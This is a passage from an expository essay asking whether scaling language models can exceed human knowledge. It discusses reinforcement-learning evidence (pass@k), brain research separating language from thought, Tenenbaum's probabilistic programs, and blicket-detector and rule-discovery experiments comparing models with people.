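AlphaZero needed conditions that most of life lacks. The rules were fixed and known exactly, so it could simulate millions of games. They also determined the result of each game beyond dispute. Self-play kept the difficulty right because the opponent was equally strong, and every decisive game had a winner to learn from. Mathematics comes close to these conditions when a program checks the proofs. Programming comes fairly close, though tests can miss errors. In history or public policy, no program can check whether an answer is right.

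David Silver, who led the AlphaGo and AlphaZero projects, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, want to extend the approach beyond games. According to Amii's *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025), their 2025 paper *Welcome to the Era of Experience* proposes that AI systems should learn autonomously from their own interactions and observations instead of solely from human data. Crouse's *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?* (2025) reports that Silver and Sutton present such agents as a path to superhuman intelligence and build on DeepMind's AlphaProof.

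Silver and Sutton agree with the critics that human data is not enough, but conclude that developers should get data from a different source, which counts as scaling in the broad sense. As VentureBeat notes, their paper is conceptual and forward-looking. It gives a reason to expect AlphaZero's success to spread, but experiments on language models are needed to show whether it does.

### Does this training add abilities?

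Those experiments have produced a long dispute. To follow it, one needs a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

A model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts has a pass@1 of 1 per cent, a pass@100 of 63 per cent and a pass@256 of 92 per cent. A high value at large k means the model can produce the solution, even if it rarely does.

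Training can raise a model's average success while narrowing that range. Imagine a test with two problems. The base model, meaning the model before reinforcement learning, solves the first in 10 per cent of attempts and the second in 1 per cent. After training, it solves the first in 60 per cent of attempts and the second never. Its average scores are then:

| Attempts per problem (k) | Base model | After training |
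|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% | 30% |
| 8 | 32% | 50% |
| 64 | 74% | 50% |
| 256 | 96% | 50% |

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They tested base models and their trained versions on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead with 128 attempts per problem. They concluded that the training made the models find correct solutions more often without giving them new ways to reason.

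Lucky guesses are unlikely to explain these results, although a model will guess some answers if it has enough attempts. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning for the hardest school-level problems that the models had solved. The base model had answered 25 of these, and for 24 it had produced at least one valid line of reasoning. Guessing is also unlikely in programming, where a solution must pass every test.

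Even so, the result supports premise 1 less than it appears to, because it compares a trained model with its base model, not with human text. A solution that the base model produces once in a thousand attempts may combine steps in a way that no person ever wrote down. If training makes the model produce that solution reliably, its range hasn't grown by this measure, but that doesn't make the solution a summary of what people have written.

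Yue and colleagues limited their claim to current methods, and suggested longer training and interaction over many turns as ways to go further. The usual method gets stuck because it learns by reinforcing successful attempts at a problem, so if every attempt fails, it has nothing to reinforce. AlphaZero avoided this because self-play always gave it games it could win.

Several groups have tried to get past the obstacle. ProRL trained a model for much longer. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that the model's range kept expanding on some difficult programming tasks and unfamiliar problems but levelled off on others. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) used families of problems on which the base model failed in every sampled attempt. Training first rewarded partial progress and later required a complete solution, and the model went suddenly from failure to mastery.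 What it learned also transferred to recombined versions of the problems, but it still failed on those that needed a transformed approach.

*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) found that reinforcement learning could combine skills into new ones if the model had already learned the component skills. Otherwise it only amplified existing abilities. The experiments were controlled and used small models, but they are enough to refute the claim that reinforcement learning can never add an ability.

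The newest results suggest that reinforcement learning seldom enables models to solve problems they couldn't solve before. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared twenty publicly released models with the models they started from and divided each improvement into parts. A model can improve by finishing more of its answers within the allowed length, or by being right more often when it finishes. Yang used "reach" only for solving problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts, minus the problems that the starting model solved but the trained model got wrong in all eight. Reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four sets of physics and mathematics problems.

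Yang then examined 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved, and only about five of the successes held up when Yang resampled or read the answers. One of the twenty models was a version of ProRL. Its improvement on physics, at the answer length used in training, came from finishing more of its answers. But eighteen of the twenty models had at most 7 billion parameters, and all twenty started from models that could already reason at length, so the study provides little evidence about the largest systems.

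*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) offers an explanation for the conflicting findings. During reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model's internal representations stay close to those of the base model, so it improves mostly on easy problems. It can learn to solve hard ones, but tends to forget easy ones in the process, and these losses can hide the gains in the overall score.

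Tang and colleagues report that their trillion-parameter model first became able to solve a wider range of problems and then solved them more reliably. They call these phases "discovery" and "sharpening". This is the developers' account of their own model. They also say the discovery phase unlocked "dormant pathways", which a sceptic could take to mean that the model already had the abilities.

On present evidence, most of the measured improvement is in reliability. Reliability matters more than it may seem to, because long tasks consist of many steps. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time completes a 100-step task about once in 38,000 attempts, while one that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time succeeds in more than a third of attempts. For practical purposes, the second model can do a task that the first cannot, even though both are capable of every step in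 it.

### Where the word "summarising" fits

"Summarising" is still a fair word for how a language model recalls facts and for what it learns from human ratings.

The word "summarising" describes the computations inside a network less well. A rule for adding angles does condense the sums that the network trained on, as Kepler's ellipses condensed the astronomer Tycho Brahe's observations. A critic may call this summarising, but then much of science is summarising too, and premise 1 no longer identifies a limit. If the critic uses the word more strictly, premise 1 leaves out something that networks demonstrably learn, although Vafa and colleagues showed that they often learn a shortcut instead.

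"Selecting" describes training on checkable answers better than "summarising" does, because this training reinforces attempts that pass a check, whether or not they resemble what people wrote. A process like this can produce a proof that no mathematician had found. "Summarising" also doesn't cover the results that an agent gets back from its tools.

Premise 2 also lists posing problems and setting goals. AlphaZero did neither, and didn't need to in order to become better at Go than any human.

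## Does the brain's separation of language from thought matter?

Another argument for premise 3 comes from neuroscience. Language and reasoning depend on largely separate parts of the human brain, and a person can lose one while keeping the other. Some critics infer that a language model reproduces only our capacity for language, so making the model larger won't make it think.

*Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) reviews the two kinds of study that provide most of the evidence about brains. In the first kind, a volunteer reads sentences and then lists of invented words, such as "blunker", while a scanner tracks activity across the brain. The areas that respond more strongly to the sentences make up the language network, which lies mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes. It responds to speech, writing and signing,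 and it is active both when people understand language and when they produce it. The researchers then measure activity in the same areas while the volunteer does tasks that need thought but no sentences.

Fedorenko and colleagues report that the language network is largely "silent" when people do arithmetic, solve formal logic problems, use working memory, read computer code or think about what someone else believes. Hard problems, including code, engage a different set of areas called the multiple demand network, and thinking about other minds engages a third network. In *The role of domain-general cognitive control in language comprehension*, Fedorenko mentions one exception, a language region in the left frontal lobe that responded to some of the non-linguistic tasks.

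Brain scans show which areas are active during a task, but not whether the task requires them. To find out, researchers study people with aphasia, a loss of language that usually follows a stroke. People with global aphasia, the most severe form, can neither produce nor understand more than a few words. Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023) note in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* that some people with global aphasia can still play chess, do arithmetic and reason about cause and effect. Others can plan, or work out what another person believes. Conversely, people with Williams syndrome, a genetic disorder, often have intellectual disabilities although their language is close to typical.

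### How secure is the evidence?

Some studies of aphasia do link language loss to poorer reasoning. Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues (2015), in *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment*, report that people with worse aphasia also do worse on two reasoning tests that use no words. One involves sorting cards by shape, colour or number, and the other, Raven's Matrices, involves choosing the piece that completes a pattern. *Is There a Causal Link between the Left Lateralization of Language*, a review of this work, adds that aphasia did more harm on problems that required working out a relation than on those that only required matching a picture. That would make sense if people silently talk themselves through the harder problems.

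Fedorenko and colleagues reply that the language areas lie close to areas that support reasoning, so one stroke can damage both, and a correlation across patients doesn't show that either ability depends on the other. A few people with almost no language but intact reasoning are enough to show that this reasoning can go on without language, though not that language never helps. The same ambiguity affects *Lesion-symptom mapping reveals differential relationships between language and precise versus approximate numeracy*, which compared patients' brain damage with their skill at number tasks. Patients with damage to language areas tended to have difficulty with exact calculation, but the link was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for the severity of each patient's aphasia. Exact calculation may draw on language, or the same injuries may have harmed both.

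*Dissociating Language and Thought in Human Reasoning* avoids the problem of large injuries by testing healthy adults. Researchers used brief stimulation to inhibit part of Broca's area, a region of the left frontal lobe associated with grammar. The volunteers became worse at reasoning about sentence structure but not at logical deduction. Inhibiting a site associated with logic produced the opposite pattern, but that result was not statistically significant.

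Another worry is that a test without words may still make people use words in their heads. *Neural basis of linguistic factors involved in thought* gives the example of putting pictures in order to tell a story. Test designers class this as non-verbal, although working out the story may well involve language. In *Seeing inferences*, people who drew simple logical conclusions from watching a scene used a brain network similar to the one for verbal reasoning. The researchers suggest the networks are similar because both kinds of reasoning depend on logic, not because people put the scene into words.

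A harder objection, which *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) points out, is that separate circuits in adults don't show that language and thought develop separately. Someone who loses language at sixty has had a lifetime of learning through it. Fedorenko and colleagues answer that deaf children whose hearing parents don't know sign language can still learn mathematics and work out chains of cause and effect, though they may spend years with almost no language. The deprivation harms them and delays some kinds of reasoning. The language network is already distinct by the age of four, but little is known about what happens between six months and three years, when children begin to connect words with meanings.

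Some linguists reject the view that language is a tool for communication. Watumull, in *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool*, argues that language creates thoughts and that people use it primarily to communicate with themselves. Whatever language is for, the argument about AI depends only on the claim that much complex thought can continue without the language network. The evidence for that claim is strong, at least in adults.

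### Formal and functional competence

Mahowald and colleagues use the separation of language from thought to ask what language models have learned. They distinguish two abilities that we tend to confuse when we judge a speaker. Formal competence means getting the form of a language right. For example, an English speaker knows to say "the keys to the old, wooden kitchen cabinet are on the table", not "is on the table", even though the singular "cabinet" is next to the verb. Functional competence means using language to do things in the world, which takes reasoning, factual knowledge, understanding of other people and keeping track of a situation. A model that writes "Arthur doesn't own a dog. The dog is brown." has made no grammatical mistake but has failed to keep track of the situation.

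They found that models about the size of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, already had a good deal of formal competence, and that later models levelled off near the human standard. Functional competence improved less consistently with scale, and developers turned to specialised training and outside tools to raise it. The paper's examples of failure, such as GPT-3's trouble with three-digit addition, are now old, but the distinction is still useful because it explains why fluent prose is weak evidence of good reasoning, in a machine or in a person.

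Mahowald and colleagues left open the possibility that models trained on language could achieve functional competence. People put so much of what they know into words that, in principle, a model could acquire much of it from text alone. They suggested that a successful model would need, or at least benefit from, separate mechanisms for the two kinds of competence, which designers could build in or which could develop during training. But they granted that, in theory, a system without this separation could behave the same way.

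### From the brain to the language model

Benjamin Riley, whom Futurism describes as the founder of Cognitive Resonance, drew a much stronger conclusion in his November 2025 essay for The Verge. He starts from the premise that chatbots are fundamentally models of language, which work by finding correlations between tokens. He then presents the scans and the aphasia cases as proof that thinking is largely independent of language, and also cites babies, who explore and experiment before they can talk. From this he infers that language models emulate the communicative function of language and not the separate process of thinking, however many data centres companies build. He adds that a person who loses language can still reason and fall in love, whereas a language model stripped of language would have nothing left.

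The remark about data centres is much stronger than the essay's claim that there is little reason to expect success. Futurism reported the stronger version, that language models are "fundamentally incapable of being intelligent". In *The Larger Language Mistake*, a reply to Riley, rollofthedice2 also takes him to be using neuroscience to rule something out.

Riley considers the objection that a machine might become intelligent in its own way, as chess programs did. He accepts that this is possible but sees no obvious reason to expect general intelligence from training on text, because people know many things, such as how to ride a bicycle, that they can't easily write down. This reply is reasonable, but it depends on what text contains and what a network can learn from it, and the layout of the brain provides little evidence about either.

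### Does the separation carry over?

The meaning of "language" changes partway through Riley's argument. In the brain studies, it means processing words and grammar, which the language network does. In "language model", it means text, which people write using more than their language network. Someone who writes out a solution to an equation uses the language network for the sentences and the multiple demand network for the algebra. A model that learns to predict that text trains on the results of both. It may still learn a shortcut instead of the algebra, as happened with the planetary orbits.

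Programming is a good test of whether language models can do only what the brain's language network does. That network responds little when people read code, so a machine limited to that network's functions should program poorly. But language models write programs that pass demanding tests. They learned to do this partly from code and from rewards for working programs, and many also train on images, so today's models aren't purely models of language. Riley's comparison with the person who loses language has a similar weakness. A language model learns from text as a child learns through the senses. A person deprived of all sensory experience from birth would presumably have very little to think about, but that wouldn't show that the brain can only sense.

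Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, searched the models for circuits. A circuit is a small part of a network, generally no more than 5 per cent of it, that is enough to perform a particular task. One such task is continuing "The keys on the cabinet" with "are". To test a proposed circuit, the researchers keep its activity as it is and replace the activity everywhere else with what the network produces for "The key on the cabinet". If the model still continues with "are", the circuit contains what the model needs for that task.

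Hanna and colleagues did this for five formal and five functional tasks in five models. If models were organised like brains, the circuits for formal tasks should share many components with one another and few with the circuits for functional tasks. In fact, the formal circuits shared few components with either group. But when the researchers tested the circuits on other tasks, the circuits did better on tasks of their own type. So some separation has developed in these models, although they have no single region like the language network. Models can therefore improve at reasoning without a brain-like division of labour. As Hanna and colleagues note, if models are already divided and still struggle with functional tasks, the division alone isn't enough for good reasoning.

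### Starting with a model of the world

The cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum, one of Mahowald's co-authors, makes a more careful case in *Language Is Not All You Need* (2026), based on the order in which an intelligence acquires its abilities. Animals and infants start with some capacity to model a changing world, predict what their actions will do and choose the actions that serve their goals. Language comes later and greatly extends these abilities. Scaling instead starts with a simple mechanism for learning predictive patterns, in the hope that world models, reasoning and social understanding will emerge. He thinks this difference explains why models can get a perfect score on a hard mathematics contest and still stumble on one for young children.

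Tenenbaum calls scaling "a bet worth pursuing, at least if you have a trillion dollars". He doubts that it is the best way to understand the brain or to build machines with truly human-like intelligence, but he does not say that it must fail. He also gives language a larger role in thought than Riley does, describing it as a medium for long-term planning and problem solving.

His alternative still uses the language model, but only to translate sentences into a probabilistic program, which includes chance events and so describes many ways a situation could turn out. A separate procedure then works out which of those possibilities fit the evidence. Tenenbaum and his colleagues tried this on questions about sports such as canoe racing, and a simplified version shows how it works.

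Suppose we hear that Sam and Kay beat Val and Gale in a boat race, and we want to know whether Sam is strong. The language model writes a program in which each paddler is equally likely to be strong or weak, the boat with more strong paddlers wins, and a coin toss decides ties. It turns the race report into an instruction to keep only the simulated races that Sam and Kay win, and the question into an instruction to count how often Sam is strong in them. The pair wins 11 races in 16 if Sam is strong and 5 in 16 if Sam is weak. The two cases were equally likely at first, so the probability that Sam is strong rises from 50 per cent to 11/16, or about 69 per cent.

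Then we learn that Val had a stomach virus. The language model adds this to the program by making Val paddle like a weak athlete, whatever her usual strength. Sam and Kay now win 14 races in 16 if Sam is strong and 8 in 16 if Sam is weak, so the probability that Sam is strong becomes 14/22, or about 64 per cent. Beating a sick opponent is weaker evidence of strength, and the program's result reflects this even though nobody wrote a rule about viruses into it beforehand.

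In the real experiments, volunteers invented complications of this kind, and the system's answers were much closer to human judgements than those of a language model reasoning only in words. In another study, a language model turned descriptions of stacked red and yellow blocks into simulations. The simulations predicted fairly well which colour people expected to fall if someone bumped the table.

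Tenenbaum calls the work preliminary. In each area where such models predict people's judgements well, human scientists wrote at least part of the code that describes the world. The experiments also measure agreement with people, which is the right test for a theory of the mind but provides little evidence about how to surpass the human mind.

The language model in the prototype also does more than translate. It generates the assumptions that illness affects performance and that stronger athletes probably try harder. The model learned to make these claims about the world mostly from text. The prototype is good evidence that exact inference helps a language model, but it is also evidence against the idea that models learn only the rules of a language from text. Tenenbaum thinks current practice, in which the language model does the thinking and calls on other programs as tools, reverses the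 proper roles. Yet an agent that writes a simulation, runs it and uses the result goes through many of the same steps, and scaling in the broad sense already includes such agents.

### What a child learns from so little

The best argument for Tenenbaum's approach is how little data a child needs. Mahowald and colleagues estimate that a ten-year-old has heard 10 to 100 million words. Chinchilla trained on roughly ten thousand times the higher figure. Grammar doesn't explain the difference, because in a competition that limited models to the number of words a child hears, one model scored 86 per cent on a test of English grammar on which people score 89. This suggests that most of the extra text goes towards learning the abilities Mahowald and colleagues call functional.

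Children acquire much of that without reading anything. Infants make inferences and solve problems before they can speak, and crows and octopuses do so without language. Tenenbaum points out that a mouse, whose brain is about a thousand times smaller than ours, works out how to move its body and handle objects without a huge dataset. He concludes that brains are built from the start to form models of the physical world. Text is an especially poor substitute for this early knowledge because people seldom write down what everybody already knows.

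This is better evidence of a difference between brains and language models than the location of the language network, but it doesn't show that the difference is permanent. A count of the words a child hears leaves out everything the child sees and touches. It also leaves out the structure the brain starts with, which is the result of selection among an enormous number of brains over hundreds of millions of years. Pretraining may be a slow and expensive way to acquire something that children inherit. Even if it uses data inefficiently, it can still succeed where data is plentiful.

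The problem is more serious where data is scarce. There are trillions of words about familiar subjects, but a newly discovered disease may come with only a few dozen case reports. A scientist can often make progress with those. A system that needed thousands of examples would have to get them another way, perhaps by running its own tests, or have learned from older subjects how to learn a new one quickly. If scaling supplied neither ability, the system could know everything already written and still take longer than a good doctor to understand the new disease.

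## Can language models learn by running tests?

Psychologists use a toy machine called the blicket detector to study how children learn from their own experiments. Alison Gopnik and David Sobel introduced it in 2000. The machine lights up when certain objects, known as "blickets", are on it. Because the machine and the word are both invented, learners can't use general knowledge to work out which objects are blickets, so they have to try things and watch what happens.

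The machine follows one of two rules. Under the OR rule, any single blicket turns it on. Under the AND rule, all the blickets must be on the machine together to activate it. The learner must work out which objects are blickets and which rule applies. Both kinds of rule are common in everyday life. Either an intruder or the wind can set off a burglar alarm, while a heart attack may require both high cholesterol and a genetic susceptibility.

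### How much a test can teach

A test is useful if it rules out explanations that were possible before. Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, put a number on this with a measure called information gain. If N explanations fit the evidence before a test and M fit it afterwards, then

$$\text{information gain} = \log_2 \frac{N}{M}$$

so each halving of the possibilities is worth one bit.

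Suppose there are four objects, any of which may be blickets. There are 16 possible sets of blickets, including the empty set, and either rule (OR or AND) could go with any set, so the learner starts with 32 explanations. The learner puts objects 1 and 2 on the machine together, and it lights up. If the rule is OR, at least one of the two must be a blicket, which is true of 12 sets. If the rule is AND, every blicket must already be on the machine, so objects 3 and 4 aren't blickets. That leaves 4 sets: both objects, only the first, only the second, or none. (The empty set counts because the usual program for this task treats "all blickets are present" as true when there are none.) In total, 16 explanations remain, so the learner gains log₂(32/16), or one bit, of information.

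Later tests can rule out more explanations. If the machine then stays dark with object 1 alone, 6 explanations remain. If it also stays dark with object 2 alone, the only explanation left is that objects 1 and 2 are the blickets and the rule is AND. Three tests were enough only because the learner happened to start with the right pair.

Adults usually begin by testing one object at a time. The table shows how many of the 32 explanations remain possible after such tests when objects 1 and 2 are the blickets.

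| Object tested alone | OR rule: result | OR rule: explanations left | AND rule: result | AND rule: explanations left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | on | 10 | off | 22 |
| 2 | on | 5 | off | 17 |
| 3 | off | 2 | off | 14 |
| 4 | off | 1 | off | 12 |

Four tests are enough to find the answer under the OR rule. Under the AND rule, the machine stays dark in all four tests, and 12 explanations still fit the results. A learner who stops testing at that point will probably get the answer wrong.

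### Children and language models in 2023

Language models did worse than children in the first comparisons between them. In *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) tested Gopnik's thesis that language models pass on knowledge but don't discover it. They predicted that models would identify the usual uses of familiar objects but have trouble finding new ones.

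In one problem from the innovation part of their study, the participant had to draw a circle without a compass and could choose a ruler, a teapot or a stove. People associate rulers with compasses, but the teapot has a round bottom to trace. In the imitation part, the participant only had to say which object goes best with a compass, and the expected answer was the ruler. The researchers tested 42 children aged 3 to 7, 30 adults and five models.

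| | Imitation | Innovation |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 88.4% | 85.2% |
| Adults | 84.9% | 95.7% |
| GPT-4 | 83.3% | 75.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73.1% | 58.9% |
| Claude | 69.9% | 58.2% |
| FLAN-T5 | 74.8% | 45.7% |
| text-davinci-003 | 59.9% | 8.9% |

On the innovation part, text-davinci-003 was right far less often than the third of the time expected from random choice, so the familiar association was pulling it towards the wrong object, much as Gopnik's thesis predicts. But GPT-4, which OpenAI released a few months later, came within ten percentage points of the children. Yiu and colleagues couldn't tell whether it had improved because it also trained on images or because of feedback from human raters. Either way, two models from the same company differed so much that these results are a poor basis for claims about what language models can never do.

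The blicket results were worse. Four-year-olds played freely with a virtual detector, found the blickets and used them to make the machine go. The researchers then described the children's tests to several models in words, for example by saying that the machine had lit up with the blue and red objects on it, and asked whether the red one was a blicket. Some prompts in *Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses* (2022) gave more help by describing a striped machine that followed the AND rule and a dotted one that followed the OR rule, then asking which one a new machine resembled. The models still couldn't infer the right kind of rule from the evidence. *Comparing Machines and Children* (2023) found that causal reasoning was the weakest area of Google's LaMDA model, and suggested that this kind of learning may require first-hand exploration and can't come from language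 alone.

However, these models only read a record of tests that a child chose, so the experiments measured how well they could interpret evidence, not whether they could gather it. There was also some contamination, as in a few cases the models cited the researchers' own published papers on blickets as the source of their answers.

### Letting the models choose

GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, turned the task into a text game in which a model put objects on the machine or took them off, one at a time, for up to 32 moves. Each game had four or eight objects, two of them blickets. With eight objects, there were 512 possible explanations. For comparison, the researchers wrote a program that always made the move with the highest expected information gain. It found the right answer every time under both rules.

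The language models, which included GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, did not. They did worse with eight objects than with four, and worse with the AND rule than with the OR rule. At times, some of them ruled out explanations more slowly than a program that moved objects at random.

The models failed only partly because they chose poor tests. When GX-Chen and colleagues gave them the record of the comparison program's moves, which contained all the evidence they needed, every model scored higher on the AND rule. But only DeepSeek-R1 came close to a perfect score, because the others also misread good evidence.

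Human adults make a similar mistake. When the evidence points to an AND rule, they often still assume OR, while four-year-olds follow the evidence. GX-Chen and colleagues suspect that the models picked up this habit from text written mostly by adults. If so, this counts in favour of premise 1, because the models would have absorbed people's bad reasoning habits along with their knowledge.

GX-Chen and colleagues also compared the models with the children who explored freely in *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (2022). The children explored about equally under both rules, but the models tried fewer combinations under the OR rule. The researchers treat this as another sign of bias. It may be, but single-object tests settle the OR rule sooner, so a learner who stopped once the answer was clear would also explore less.

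The researchers found a simple remedy. They had the models write down many different explanations, discarded duplicates and treated the rest as equally likely. They then told the models to choose tests that would eliminate as many explanations as possible. With enough explanations on the list, the models explored better and did as well on the AND rule as on the OR rule, without any retraining. The models could evidently consider an AND rule, but by default they seldom gave it enough weight.

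### Adults against six models

In their 2026 study, Samiei and colleagues ran the four-object task with 306 adults, and called the blickets "nexioms" so that nobody would recognise the experiment. A third of the adults chose their own tests. Another third watched the tests and results of someone in the first group. The remaining third proposed their own tests but saw the results of someone else's tests. Half of each group faced the OR rule and half the AND rule. Participants learned that these were the two possible rules only after they had finished exploring.

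Six language models chose their own tests in 24 runs per rule. To succeed, a person or model had to name exactly the right objects and the right rule.

| | AND rule | OR rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adults choosing their own tests | 34 of 51 (67%) | 48 of 51 (94%) |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 (92%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 24 (63%) | 23 of 24 (96%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 (42%) | 19 of 24 (79%) |
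| DeepSeek reasoner | 8 of 24 (33%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 (25%) | 18 of 24 (75%) |
| DeepSeek chat | 1 of 24 (4%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

On the AND rule, GPT-5 did better than the typical adult, and the other models did worse, some much worse. The 24 runs covered only six arrangements of blickets, four times each, so they are weaker evidence than 24 independent trials would be. Even so, GPT-5's result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a language model can't learn by testing.

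Samiei and colleagues draw a less favourable conclusion, that models still lag behind the "top-performing" human explorers. But the researchers chose those six people for each rule because they had made no mistakes, so no model could have beaten them on accuracy. Comparing efficiency is fairer. On the AND rule, the top group needed an average of 8.5 tests. GPT-5 needed 10.4 in its successful runs, slightly fewer than the 11.2 needed by all the adults who succeeded.

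The averages also suggest that adults fail because they stop testing too soon. Adults who faced the AND rule averaged 9.6 tests overall, and those who succeeded averaged 11.2, so the 17 who failed must have averaged about six. Someone who has tried each object alone still has 12 explanations to choose from. Two more tests have only four possible combinations of results, too few to tell 12 explanations apart.

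Choosing the tests themselves helped people a good deal. Under the AND rule, 69 per cent of the adults who chose identified the right objects, compared with 45 per cent of those who watched. This is probably because people who choose can test the idea they have in mind at that moment, while observers have to rely on tests designed around someone else's. Adults who saw results from another person's tests did worst, at 12 per cent, but that figure is harder to interpret because results that don't belong to one's own tests may be confusing.

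The paper also states that language models don't consistently gain from choosing their own tests. The experiment can't show this because no model took part in the watching condition, which leaves nothing to compare their scores with.

### Trying to prove oneself wrong

A good experimenter also looks for results that would disprove a favourite idea. In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule, and asked them to discover it by proposing other triples. The rule was that the numbers increase. Someone who suspects "even numbers going up by two" might propose 8, 10, 12 and get a yes, but that triple fits both rules. Proposing 3, 7, 20 would also get a yes, which would refute the guess because that triple doesn't fit it. Only six of the 29 got the rule right at their first announcement, though 21 found it eventually.

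*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on a version of this game, three of them both with and without written reasoning. Each model had 45 turns, and on each turn it stated its current guess, proposed a triple and learned whether the triple fitted the rule. In every case, the models proposed more triples that agreed with their own guess than triples that contradicted it. Qwen3-32B, when it reasoned first, proposed about one contradicting triple for every seven confirming ones and found 41 per cent of the rules. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed about two for every three and found 73 per cent.

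Confirming tests are useful when the true rule is narrower than the guess, because only they can refute it. Someone who guesses "even numbers" when the rule is "even numbers going up by two" will learn more from testing 2, 10, 40 than from testing any odd number. But most of the hidden rules in this experiment were broad, so contradicting tests were usually the better choice.

Psychologists have found ways to help people with this problem, and Jhaveri and colleagues tried two of them on the models. The first is to propose a triple that reverses some property of the last one. The second is to look for two rules, the hidden one and another that covers everything it excludes, so that a triple that fails the hidden rule is still treated as evidence about the other. This advice raised the average share of rules found from 42 to 56 per cent among models that reasoned before answering, but made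 little reliable difference to the others.

The researchers then trained two Qwen models on tests that the same models had proposed while following the first piece of advice. Both then did better without the advice at the number game and at the blicket task, which had not been part of the training. The smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, also got better at correcting its mistakes in mathematics. When it could retry problems it had got wrong, it eventually solved 60 per cent of one competition's problems, up from 33 per cent. The larger model's gain in mathematics was too small to rule out chance.

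Extra training on 72,000 examples of proposed tests improved the poor habits seen in these experiments, and the improvement carried over to problems of a different kind. This bears directly on premise 3, because a critic could otherwise say that such habits are what we should expect from a system that learned from human text. Ordinary reasoning ability doesn't seem to be enough by itself to improve them. Three Qwen models found more rules when they reasoned first, but a smaller share of their tests were contradicting ones.

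Knowing when to stop testing is a separate skill. Hugging Face's *Can LLMs Play the Game of Science* used Eleusis, a card game in which players deduce a secret rule by proposing cards. After every card, each of 12 models had to decide whether to announce its theory or keep testing. Scores varied widely, and the models with the strongest reasoning did not always win. Some models announced theories recklessly, and others waited too long. Hugging Face argues that most tests of reasoning don't measure this skill because they give the model a fixed set of evidence and require a single answer.

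### When the rule changes

By 2026 the ordinary blicket task had become too easy for some models. Alderete, Benthall and colleagues (2026) found in *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* that Claude Sonnet 4.5, given only a description of the task, solved it in every run under both rules.

They therefore made the machine less predictable. In one version, an AND rule with two blickets switched without warning to an AND rule with three different ones, so a theory that a model had confirmed several times no longer worked. In the runs that gave Claude some evidence of the change, it identified the new rule 73.3 per cent of the time. In all eight failures it named all five objects as blickets, so it seems to have detected a change but not narrowed down what had changed.

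The researchers, who work at the company Amigo AI, then added scaffolding, meaning extra instructions and programs around the model. They gave Claude a written plan with four stages: test single objects, test combinations, review the evidence, and verify the conclusion. With this plan, Claude identified the new rule 93.9 per cent of the time. As a side effect, in 28 per cent of runs it tested just enough to trigger the change and then answered before noticing it. Adding a second, smaller model to watch for signs of a change and send a warning cut this to 6 per cent.

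Alderete and colleagues see this as evidence that better architecture can supply an ability that scaling doesn't. But they used only one model for the reasoning, so the study can't show what a larger one would have done without help. The scaffolding also contained part of the answer, because people had written into the monitor the idea that the rule might change. A learner on its own would need to come up with that idea.

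When the machine was unreliable, Claude got about three quarters of the problems right with or without scaffolding. If the right objects turn the machine on only 70 per cent of the time, they will fail twice in a row 9 per cent of the time, so a learner has to repeat tests to tell bad luck from a wrong theory. When the order of the objects mattered, Claude solved 20 per cent of the problems without scaffolding and 30 per cent with it, a difference that could easily be chance. These failures are more worrying than the old difficulty with AND rules, because noise and hidden variables are normal in real experiments.

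### Games without instructions

The blicket detector tests exploration on a very small scale. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* used a more open-ended test, the game *Little Alchemy 2*, in which players combine elements to discover new ones. Most models discovered fewer elements than people did, although OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, was an exception. The other models mainly tried combinations whose results were uncertain, while people also considered which discoveries would open up further combinations.

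The largest test of this kind comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet and Mike Knoop co-founded to measure how well AI systems cope with unfamiliar problems. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a collection of small video games that come without instructions, so players must work out what the controls do and how to win. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has at most five keys, an undo button and the ability to click any cell. A player might press a key, see a block slide until it hits a wall, notice that another block has changed colour, and guess that the level ends when all the blocks match.

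The designers excluded words, numbers and familiar symbols, so players can rely only on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. They also required each game to differ from existing video games and from the others in the collection. Every game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later ones combine what the player has learned. To make sure luck wouldn't be enough, the designers had a program play at random for up to a million steps and checked that it never passed a level beyond the first.

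The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with people, so a system that finishes a level after many wasted actions gets less credit. Time spent thinking doesn't affect the score. People can solve all of the games, partly because the foundation tried each game on human players and kept only the games that met its standard for human performance.

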